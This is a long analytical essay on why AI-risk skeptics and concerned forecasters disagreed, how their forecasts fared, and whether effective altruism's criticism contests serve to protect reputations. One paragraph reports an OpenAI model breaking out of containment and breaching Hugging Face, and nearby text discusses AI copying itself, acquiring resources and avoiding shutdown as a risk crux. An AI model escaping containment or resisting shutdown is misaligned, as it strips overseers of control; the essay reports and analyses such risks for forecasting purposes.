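The simplest explanation is that participants got many arguments but little new evidence. They couldn't learn from discussion what AI would do in 2030, and many of the arguments were already familiar. FRI had also chosen skeptics who were still unpersuaded after the 2022 tournament, but that can't explain why they had found the arguments weak in the first place.

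In theory, learning what the other side believed could have changed participants' minds. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann about perfectly rational people who start with the same prior probabilities (their beliefs before seeing the evidence). If their rationality and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be identical. The paper adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. In FRI's project, people knew roughly what their opponents believed and still disagreed, apparently both because their priors differed and because they didn't fully trust one another's reasoning.

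Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, so they found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

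They also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Blake said on a call that when theory meets reality, reality usually wins, unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus had become wary of thought experiments after spending time on them at college. The concerned group knew the objection well. Stella, writing out the skeptics' case for them, observed that arguments with many steps and vague terms such as "intelligence" are often wrong. But the group thought past experience was a poor guide to something so new, so theory was the best guide available. Because the two sides disagreed about how much to trust arguments, further argument was unlikely to settle the dispute.

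*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about the AI risk debate on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. Most of the proposed cruxes in FRI's results were questions of fact, such as whether evaluators would find certain abilities. Much of the remaining dispute was about causes, including whether rapid growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely. There is less sign of a moral dispute, since several skeptics thought even a 1% risk was far too high.

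Motivated reasoning is harder to assess. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility but didn't test for it. AI safety researchers have built careers on the danger, and superforecasters owe their reputations to methods that favour caution about dramatic change, so both sides had a motive. All six members of the concerned group who changed their estimates moved towards the skeptics, but this is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it seems. Three of them moved because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, which is welcome news for someone who has spent years warning about it, and they could become less worried without conceding that they had been wrong.

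Social ties could have had a similar effect. Many of the skeptics belonged to the small community of superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. FRI lists social incentives, professional training and personality among the possible reasons for the difference in outlook, but the evidence it reports doesn't test any of them. It noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

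Different starting points and standards of evidence are the best-supported explanations, because they appear throughout the participants' forecasts and the reasons they gave. But they don't rule out groupthink. Someone who spends years among people who admire long arguments, or who distrust them, may come to share their attitude without examining it. This would be closer to what Janis meant by groupthink than deliberate silence is, and it could affect the superforecasters as easily as the AI safety researchers.

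### Scientists rarely concede either

Stubbornness of this kind also appears in debates on other subjects. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark surveyed scholars for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and only about a third reported a clear change of belief. Tetlock also helped to run the collaboration on AI. One scholar thought people hardly change their minds in adversarial collaborations and "just open them a little wider."

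None of the 29 scholars said the results had favoured the other side. When they reported a change of mind, they thought either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch and his colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may explain these answers, but also that scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to take the survey. An arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, and thought the evidence hadn't justified it. The results usually showed that both sides had exaggerated.

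If any change in probability counts, FRI's participants changed their minds more often than these scholars did. Leaving out the corrected typing error, 15 of the 22 finished with a different probability from the one they started with. But many of the changes were tiny, and a scholar who moved from 0.10% to 0.12% would probably have told Isch that they hadn't changed their mind. The survey is only a loose benchmark because Isch asked scholars whether they had changed their minds, rather than comparing their probabilities.

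The scholars' experiments also made it easier for them to agree, because when each theory turned out to hold under different conditions, both sides could accept the result without admitting defeat. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explored whether language models could help opposing scientists by organising information, structuring their debate and proposing experiments. Such help might have sped up FRI's search for cruxes, but the participants would still have had to wait for events to settle even their short-term questions.

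## How the forecasts have fared since

By mid-2025, some of the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts could be checked against events. The organisers published the first scores that September, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They scored 38 of 172 questions, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The total of 172 presumably counts the parts of the original 59 questions separately.

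### Better on AI, worse on hydrogen

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
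|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen, so four surprises out of four look bad. But rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they weren't separate mistakes.

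On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

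Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own specialities were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Such formulas do well when many questions concern rare events that don't happen or quantities that change slowly.

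The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where the technology moved quickly and less accurate where it moved slowly. The AI specialists may therefore have done well partly because specialists often expect a lot from their own field.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In 2022, superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was about ten years earlier than the median superforecaster expected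 and about five years earlier than the median expert did.

Another way to compare the two misses is the Brier score, on which lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For a gold medal by July 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. The experts were less wrong, but both groups scored much worse than a 50% forecast would have.

One reason participants gave for their low forecasts in 2022 was that AI enthusiasts had been too optimistic before. This reasoning has some support. AI Forecast Ledger grades the most prominent public predictions about AI, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor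 sample, but they suggest that discounting enthusiasts' predictions works better for sweeping claims than for a particular exam.

### Learning from the misses

The superforecasters had some warning that they were underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters gave forecasts that were much too low. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

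Forecasts for a single year can be quite accurate. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found larger misses. Respondents expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks and 62% on a test of hacking skills, but the results were 72.6% and 82%. Both forecasts were too low, as earlier ones had often been.

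Since 2025, FRI has regularly surveyed a new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. It also surveys members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the early forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize.

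Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared various people's forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By his account, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. His own 2025 forecast was a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September. He had also given a major mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have achieved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years.

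Todd has argued for years that AI matters enormously, so he isn't a neutral scorer, but his examples are easy to check and he lists some that went the other way. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

### The superforecasters catch up

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked the panel the previous summer, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists answered on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level among panellists who answered both times.

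| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by more than half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without anyone organising a debate. The most likely cause is news of AI progress, which had been outpacing forecasts all year. Still, about 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

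On some questions the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as a person.

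These dates can't show how far anyone has moved since 2022 or 2023, because the people and the definitions are different. The question also depends on opinion, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has. Such questions are easy to misread. After the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the panel, a blogger called titotal explained an error in how it had handled one, and FRI revised its report. Commenters on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* thanked both sides of the exchange, which involved no prize.

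*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that following named people avoids the problem of panels whose members change. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid and dangerous AI progress, moved their AGI forecasts later. In 2026 they moved them earlier again. These changes are some evidence that people worried about AI risk respond to events and don't just repeat their community's views.

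The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for the job. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI had come close to human performance, and gave its success with open mathematical problems as one reason for abandoning his doubts. He had also been working with a company that makes AI forecasters. His change of mind was about what AI can do. Public reversals about extinction are much harder to find, and FRI's use of aliases makes it difficult to follow most of the 2023 participants.

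### Newer estimates of the danger

From May to June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The tournament's AI specialists had said 12% by 2100. The new panel is broader, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A critic of the AI risk community could reasonably say that the earlier figure was high because so many of the specialists had ties to effective altruism. The comparison fits that explanation but can't prove it, since the two surveys also differed in wording and method.

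In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

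FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for these catastrophes, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have raised their estimates along with their expectations of AI. It does give both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a higher probability than experts did, 70% compared with 62%.

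In a different survey, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the result as a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. That is nearly 70 times the panel's 0.3% by 2030, but the two figures answer different questions, so expert estimates of AI risk need to be quoted with the question asked. AI could gain a dangerous capability without anyone using it, and a disaster that killed millions would still fall far short of a tenth of humanity.

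The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since added AI forecasters, which belong to neither camp. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the median forecasts of four leading AI models. In September 2026 these were 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the panel's. In July a model had matched superforecasters on FRI's test of forecasting skill. The models' estimates also differed from one another, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Their forecasts aren't independent of human opinion, because the models learned from a great deal of human writing, including this debate. Alexander (2026) also says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still necessary to find out how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, such as conditional ones, and the same problem affects people's forecasts of extinction.

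### The cruxes in late 2026

The events of the past three years mostly concern things that the 2023 participants had said wouldn't change their minds much. Rosenberg and colleagues reported at the time that progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes. A skeptic from the group who isn't swayed by a benchmark record today is consistent with what the group said in advance.

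In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Axios reported. This was closer to what the skeptics had asked for, which was demonstrations of dangerous behaviour that weren't just theoretical. One break-in doesn't establish that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, as the best shared crux requires, but it makes the median skeptic's 1% forecast look too low.

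The other detailed questions are further from being resolved. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, a sign that governments will intervene, but one directive falls far short of adopting five of the 12 policies on FRI's list. AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, so growth of 15% in a year looks remote, though that question runs until 2070.

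The newer forecasts allow a rough check on the 2023 question about two growing disasters. The panel gave a one-in-four chance that the first AI disaster killing 50 people or costing $100 billion would come by 2031, if one came by 2050. Multiplying that by each group's estimate of the chance of such a disaster by 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The 2023 question used different thresholds, but neither group seems to expect a rapid series of disasters.

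The concerned group also hoped to be reassured by an agreed theoretical solution to the alignment problem, but there isn't one yet. The skeptics' most informative question, whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate of the probability of extinction to 5%, remains open. The later panel does not settle it, because that panel has different members and its catastrophe question is about the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction.

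### From benchmarks to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. When it compared the tournament participants' accuracy with their estimates of risk, it found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This weakens an earlier hint in the sceptics' favour, that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried, but it doesn't support the worried side either. The test was weak, because it used 38 questions spread over several subjects, and a forecaster can be right about the price of hydrogen without knowing anything about AI.

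The case for counting the AI misses against the superforecasters starts with their reputation, which rests on short-term accuracy. They did worse than the experts when both groups' AI forecasts were tested. Each result in the first table was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, a reader who began with no idea which group understood AI better could multiply those ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Because one trend lay behind all four, a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1 is probably closer to the truth. This is useful evidence, though only about AI's abilities.

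The misses may also reflect an assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The skeptics in the 2023 project started from this assumption, which also affects forecasts of extinction. AI has been an exception so far, and some of the reasons people gave in 2022 for low estimates, such as the idea that recent progress was hype, have proved weak.

Defenders of the low estimates can answer that these never depended on AI staying weak. Even in 2023, the skeptics thought powerful AI very likely by 2100. They argued that AI systems probably wouldn't want to kill everyone, would find it very hard, and would meet resistance. A gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on the first claim and only some on the others. The flat figures for GDP and employment also support the skeptics' view that impressive abilities take time to change the world. But faster progress leaves less time to organise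 any resistance, as both optimists and pessimists in the 2026 panel agreed.

The superforecasters' own answers show roughly how much their expectations about AI should affect their estimate of extinction risk. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, they put the risk at 0.225%, or 1% if somebody built AGI by 2070. The superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it came at all, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, and a higher chance by 2070. Combining the two sets of answers gives an extinction risk between 0.4% and 1%, about two to four times the old figure.

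The calculation is crude, because it combines estimates from different people using different definitions. But it suggests that superforecasters who now expect AGI by mid-century should be noticeably more worried than they were in 2022, though still less worried than the tournament's AI experts, who said 3%. To go higher, they would have to change their minds about what goals a very capable AI system would have and whether people could stop it.

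## The case that organised self-criticism protects reputations

Events can show whose forecasts were more accurate, but not why an institution paid for criticism or what it gained by doing so. The most hostile reading treats the contests and FRI's projects as reputational defence. It has four premises:

- The criticised institutions choose the questions, the judges and the prizes.
- They reward criticism they can absorb.
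- Little that is costly to them changes afterwards.
- They or their supporters then cite the exercise as proof of openness.

An institution could control a self-criticism exercise, reward mild criticism and change nothing, without gaining anything from it. The exercise protects the institution's reputation only when someone uses it to answer critics. The argument holds even if nobody planned this.

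### Who controlled the outcome

The charge of control fits the contests much better than it fits FRI's projects, which had no judges.

| Exercise | Who paid | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 criticism contest | FTX Future Fund | A panel of people from the movement |
| Future Fund's AI prize | FTX Future Fund, which collapsed first | The fund's staff, with a limited check by superforecasters |
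| 2023 AI Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's staff |
| 2022 tournament | Not Open Philanthropy | Participants, through their own forecasts |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Open Philanthropy | Participants, through their own forecasts |

A sponsor also controls the timetable. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaints about the criticism contest began as an argument on Twitter, which he published as *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022). One participant pointed out that the contest couldn't reward excellent older criticism, and thought critics who write to the judges' schedule are more likely to share the movement's assumptions and "be fiddling with details".

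Beckstead also explained in the rules that the Future Fund wouldn't pay for any analysis it thought harmful to publish, even an excellent one that had changed the fund's probability estimates. The fund was reasonably worried about detailed plans for building AGI, but outsiders would have had no way to check how it used the rule.

Open Philanthropy had much less control over the 2023 collaboration. It suggested some of the worried participants and some reading for the skeptics, but it couldn't decide what the skeptics would conclude.

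### Whether only mild criticism won

By one count, only four of the criticism contest's 31 winners criticised effective altruism itself. The movement can welcome even those through what Michael Nielsen called "EA judo".

A post that narrowly missed a prize fits the same pattern. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the judge Gavin Leech complained that the post, "Bad Omens", had been "robbed". Leech took from it that some of the movement's recruiting puts off the people the movement needs most, and that untrained people probably shouldn't do outreach "with a prewritten bottom line". Recruiting people to a fixed conclusion can easily produce groupthink. But Leech also assumed that all his readers had seen the post, so missing a prize did little to hide it.

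The word "absorb" can make this premise impossible to refute. An institution that rejects a criticism looks defensive, and one that pays for the criticism and acts on it counts as having absorbed it. For example, the Future Fund named a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky as the kind of work that might have won $200,000 for challenging its position, and his later series, *The Most Important Century*, as the kind that would have won $200,000 as a standard reference. He was working at Open Philanthropy by the time he wrote the series. A hostile observer would conclude that the movement had captured him, while a friendly one would conclude that he had looked into the matter and changed his mind.

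A fairer test is how much the institution would have to give up if the critic were right. Some of the winning criticism was serious by that test. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems become deceptive by default below 1%. If he was right, the funder would lose one of its main reasons for making grants on AI risk.

### What changed at a cost

For AI, the premise that these exercises require little of funders is well supported. GiveWell corrected its models, but no public record links any of these exercises to a change in AI grants or in an AI funder's conflict-of-interest rules.

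Open Philanthropy awarded $300,000 in prizes in 2023, counting the separate prize for FRI's tournament. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the same funder, now Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The prizes come to about 0.15% of that, which would be a low price for protecting a reputation.

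Still, a funder may keep making the same grants because it was right. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so a funder that had cut its AI budget after reading sceptical essays about timelines would probably regret it now. But better rules about who makes decisions and how they handle conflicts of interest would have been worth having however fast AI advanced, so the lack of any documented change to those rules is harder to excuse.

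### Who has cited the exercises

There are few documented cases from 2022 to 2026 of someone citing a contest or an adversarial collaboration to answer a charge of groupthink, and even fewer of someone citing one to answer a charge of cultishness.

The clearest example is a comment Jason Schukraft made when Open Philanthropy launched its contest in 2023. Replying to David Thorstad's request for outside judges, he said he hoped the contest would be a small push against groupthink. He added that it wasn't the funder's only test of its thinking, since he was also working on an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk.

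The comment was a weak defence. In it Schukraft also called groupthink a somewhat underappreciated worry within effective altruism and invited Thorstad to discuss it further, which people don't usually do when they want to close a subject.

Thorstad still objected that many social scientists would see such a contest as "primarily confirmatory". Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy drop its focus on AI safety, and argued that only independent scrutiny could lead to such a change. A defender of the contest answered that almost no organisation lets an outside board abolish one of its main programmes. Someone else insisted that the contest was meant to inform the funder, not to "farm prestige or credibility" with third parties.

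Two other cases are weaker. Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Schukraft praised the Future Fund's prize as the sort of "openness to criticism" that was good for the communities working on AI and the long-term future, but he was announcing a replacement contest and wasn't answering anyone. Later, the forum writer who counted the four critical winners began from the movement's reputation for taking criticism well. The writer thought this reputation was partly earned, since the forum had 490 posts tagged as criticism of effective altruism, and said the contest looked at first like strong evidence, but then argued that it wasn't. This is good evidence that the reputation existed, but the writer was attacking the defence rather than using it.

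People may well say such things more often in conversation, where nobody keeps a record. But the exercises didn't silence critics, if that was their aim. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), published four months after the criticism contest's results, a critic described effective altruists as "increasingly insular, confident, and ignorant". In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said that the community now faced more critique "but there's no accountability". Transformer warned that people in the field live in a bubble where they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its article doesn't mention the contests.

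The exercises may have done more to reassure insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer had argued in 2020 that minor disagreement makes members more confident that their community can correct itself. Psychologists have tested a similar claim.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against its preferred choice. Janis recommended appointing one, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted the role worked and began testing it in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Nemeth describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

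In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth had picked the case so that everybody would favour a low figure, and they all did. Each participant then read scripted messages that seemed to come from the other three.

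Some participants found that the other three people all agreed with them. A second group read one person's sincere arguments for a high award. A third group read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case.

People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held. Sincere dissent was also better at changing participants' attitudes, according to the experiment's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*

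Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what that person really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In some groups the accomplice played a sincere dissenter. In others the accomplice played a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to oppose the script, or known to match it. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

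Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who believed the objections did no better than the other two devil's advocates, although the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that an experimenter had asked for the objections. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't hope to persuade that person.

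Later studies mostly agree, though none of them is a direct replication. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring problem that the groups could solve only by pooling what each member knew, and concluded that real disagreement helped groups decide well. In *Better Than Individuals?* (2019), O'Connor and Nemeth reviewed the research and concluded that dissent should be authentic, though Nemeth was not a neutral reviewer.

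Assigned dissent can help groups. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two forms of it in 25 groups working on a planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counter-plan. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less prone to put more money into a losing choice when their members really disagreed and they also assigned one member to be devil's advocate (*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, 2009). So a formal role may help when there is real disagreement to organise.

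This research supports some of the exercises more than others. The 2022 contest let people enter by attacking a plan they privately agreed with, and Nemeth counts red teaming among the role-playing techniques that lack authenticity. By contrast, Mowshowitz and the skeptics in FRI's collaboration clearly meant what they said. It is unclear whether paying for sincere criticism spoils it, as asking for it did in the laboratory. The comparison is loose, because entrants chose their own arguments instead of being given a script. But judges may find it easier to admire criticism they commissioned than criticism they didn't ask for.

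The experiments also suggest that FRI may have measured the wrong thing. According to Nemeth, dissent makes people think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. FRI recorded changes in probability estimates, but someone could understand the question better after eight weeks of argument without changing their estimate.

### Prizes as part of the community

The usual defence of a prize assumes that it brings in outside scrutiny, but Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat prizes as part of how the AI safety community sustains itself. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities build the community and produce its knowledge at the same time, and that each reinforces the others.

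If they are right, an insider who wins a criticism prize on the movement's forum, awarded by judges who also post there, becomes a more established member. A forecasting tournament has a similar effect because it treats probabilities as the proper way to discuss the subject, and people who reject that method can't dispute it within the tournament. But most fields of research also have prizes, meetings and shared methods that bind their members together. The argument shows that the exercises weren't fully external checks, but it doesn't show that the community's conclusions are wrong.

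In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed criticised the field but described most of the people she had interviewed as "very earnest". She complained that leading figures never have to say what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong, such as money, time and careers.

The Future Fund's prize is a counterexample, because Beckstead and colleagues said publicly that they might be wasting a great deal of money and years of effort, which few charities admit about their main programme.

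### What a body concerned only with its image would do

Defenders of the exercises can point to several things that look like honest self-examination, but some of them would also make good publicity.

The weakest evidence that the organisers cared about more than appearances is that they paid critics of the contest itself. Mowshowitz's prize was $1,000, which an organisation that cared only about appearances would also have paid. Mowshowitz also praised Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, for his excellent willingness to engage on Twitter. That was easy too, although a billionaire who argues with a sharp critic in public risks losing the argument. A less noticed rule is slightly better evidence. Vaintrob and colleagues offered 5% of the prize to the first person who referred a winning piece whose author hadn't entered it, which gave readers a reason to look for critics who had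 ignored the contest.

Unflattering results are harder to explain as publicity. Schukraft gave FRI's tournament report a prize as the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI, which gave critics a very useful quotation. A cynic could say the prize was meant to make the funder look gracious in defeat. Schukraft's admission that the winning essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much is harder to dismiss, because anyone using the contest to look open-minded would have claimed the opposite.

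Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 collaboration without knowing how it would end. Its willingness to pay doesn't prove humility, since it would have gained very good publicity if the worried researchers had won the skeptics over. But the earlier tournament had ended in stalemate, so another was an obvious possibility. When the collaboration did end that way, FRI published the result and disclosed the funder's part in choosing participants.

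The best evidence of sincerity is the Future Fund's decision to publish its probabilities and offer large prizes for changing them. An organisation worried about its image has good reason to stay vague, because outsiders can check whether published numbers ever change. It also has no reason to seek a second opinion, yet the fund planned to get one from superforecasters, whom it described as a "lay jury". FTX collapsed before anyone could find out whether the fund would have paid, so the prize is evidence of good intentions but provides little evidence of how well the design would have worked.

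### Motive and effect

On this evidence the organisers were mostly sincere, but the exercises could still have protected reputations, because supporters can cite an honest contest long after its organisers have moved on. Mowshowitz saw this danger in 2022 and thought the contest was worth holding as long as nobody came to believe that the deeper examination he wanted had already happened. Sincere organisers may be especially prone to that mistake, because they remember how much work they put into inviting criticism.

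A contest run purely for publicity can still make the sponsor's work more accurate, as long as the sponsor fixes the errors that critics find. If GiveWell had run its contest for that reason alone, its deworming estimate would still be more accurate than before.

Nemeth describes how the Catholic Church, which had abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Hitchens had called her a fraud. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to better scrutiny of the evidence. Someone less charitable would say that it let the Church look fair without seriously considering his argument. The decision is consistent with both accounts, and only a record of how the Church dealt with his points could help to choose between them.

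A sponsor's motive matters more for predicting whether it will keep inviting criticism once the criticism starts to harm it. It will probably continue if it wants to find its mistakes and stop if it wants to look good.

### Better designs

Outside judges would address the problem of the funder controlling the judging. But as defenders of Open Philanthropy's contest pointed out, they may reward arguments that don't persuade the funder. They also need to be actually independent, which is why the Future Fund planned to let a forecasting company choose its superforecaster judges.

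Nielsen suggested a second panel made up of the movement's opponents. If both panels published a list of winners, anyone could compare the two and see whether insiders had rewarded only criticism they could easily accept. Opponents might favour the most hostile entries over the most accurate, but even that would be informative, and the research on dissent suggests that sincere opponents are more useful than colleagues playing devil's advocate.

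A funder that won't invite opponents could still take its own doubts seriously. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends that decision-makers spend several days writing out why their decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a group can get to dissent without a dissenter. Interviews can also draw out doubts that a prize might miss. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field whether their community had made any big mistakes, and told them to give their own view instead of deferring to others.

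Disclosure would help outsiders check the field's claims. Ahmed told Hendrix that people on the movement's forums sometimes suggest not mentioning a project's ties to effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly, document how they verified their claims and disclose the results of red teaming. The code is meant to let outsiders challenge the claims of even a close-knit community, but a researcher could follow it fully and still ignore the challenges.

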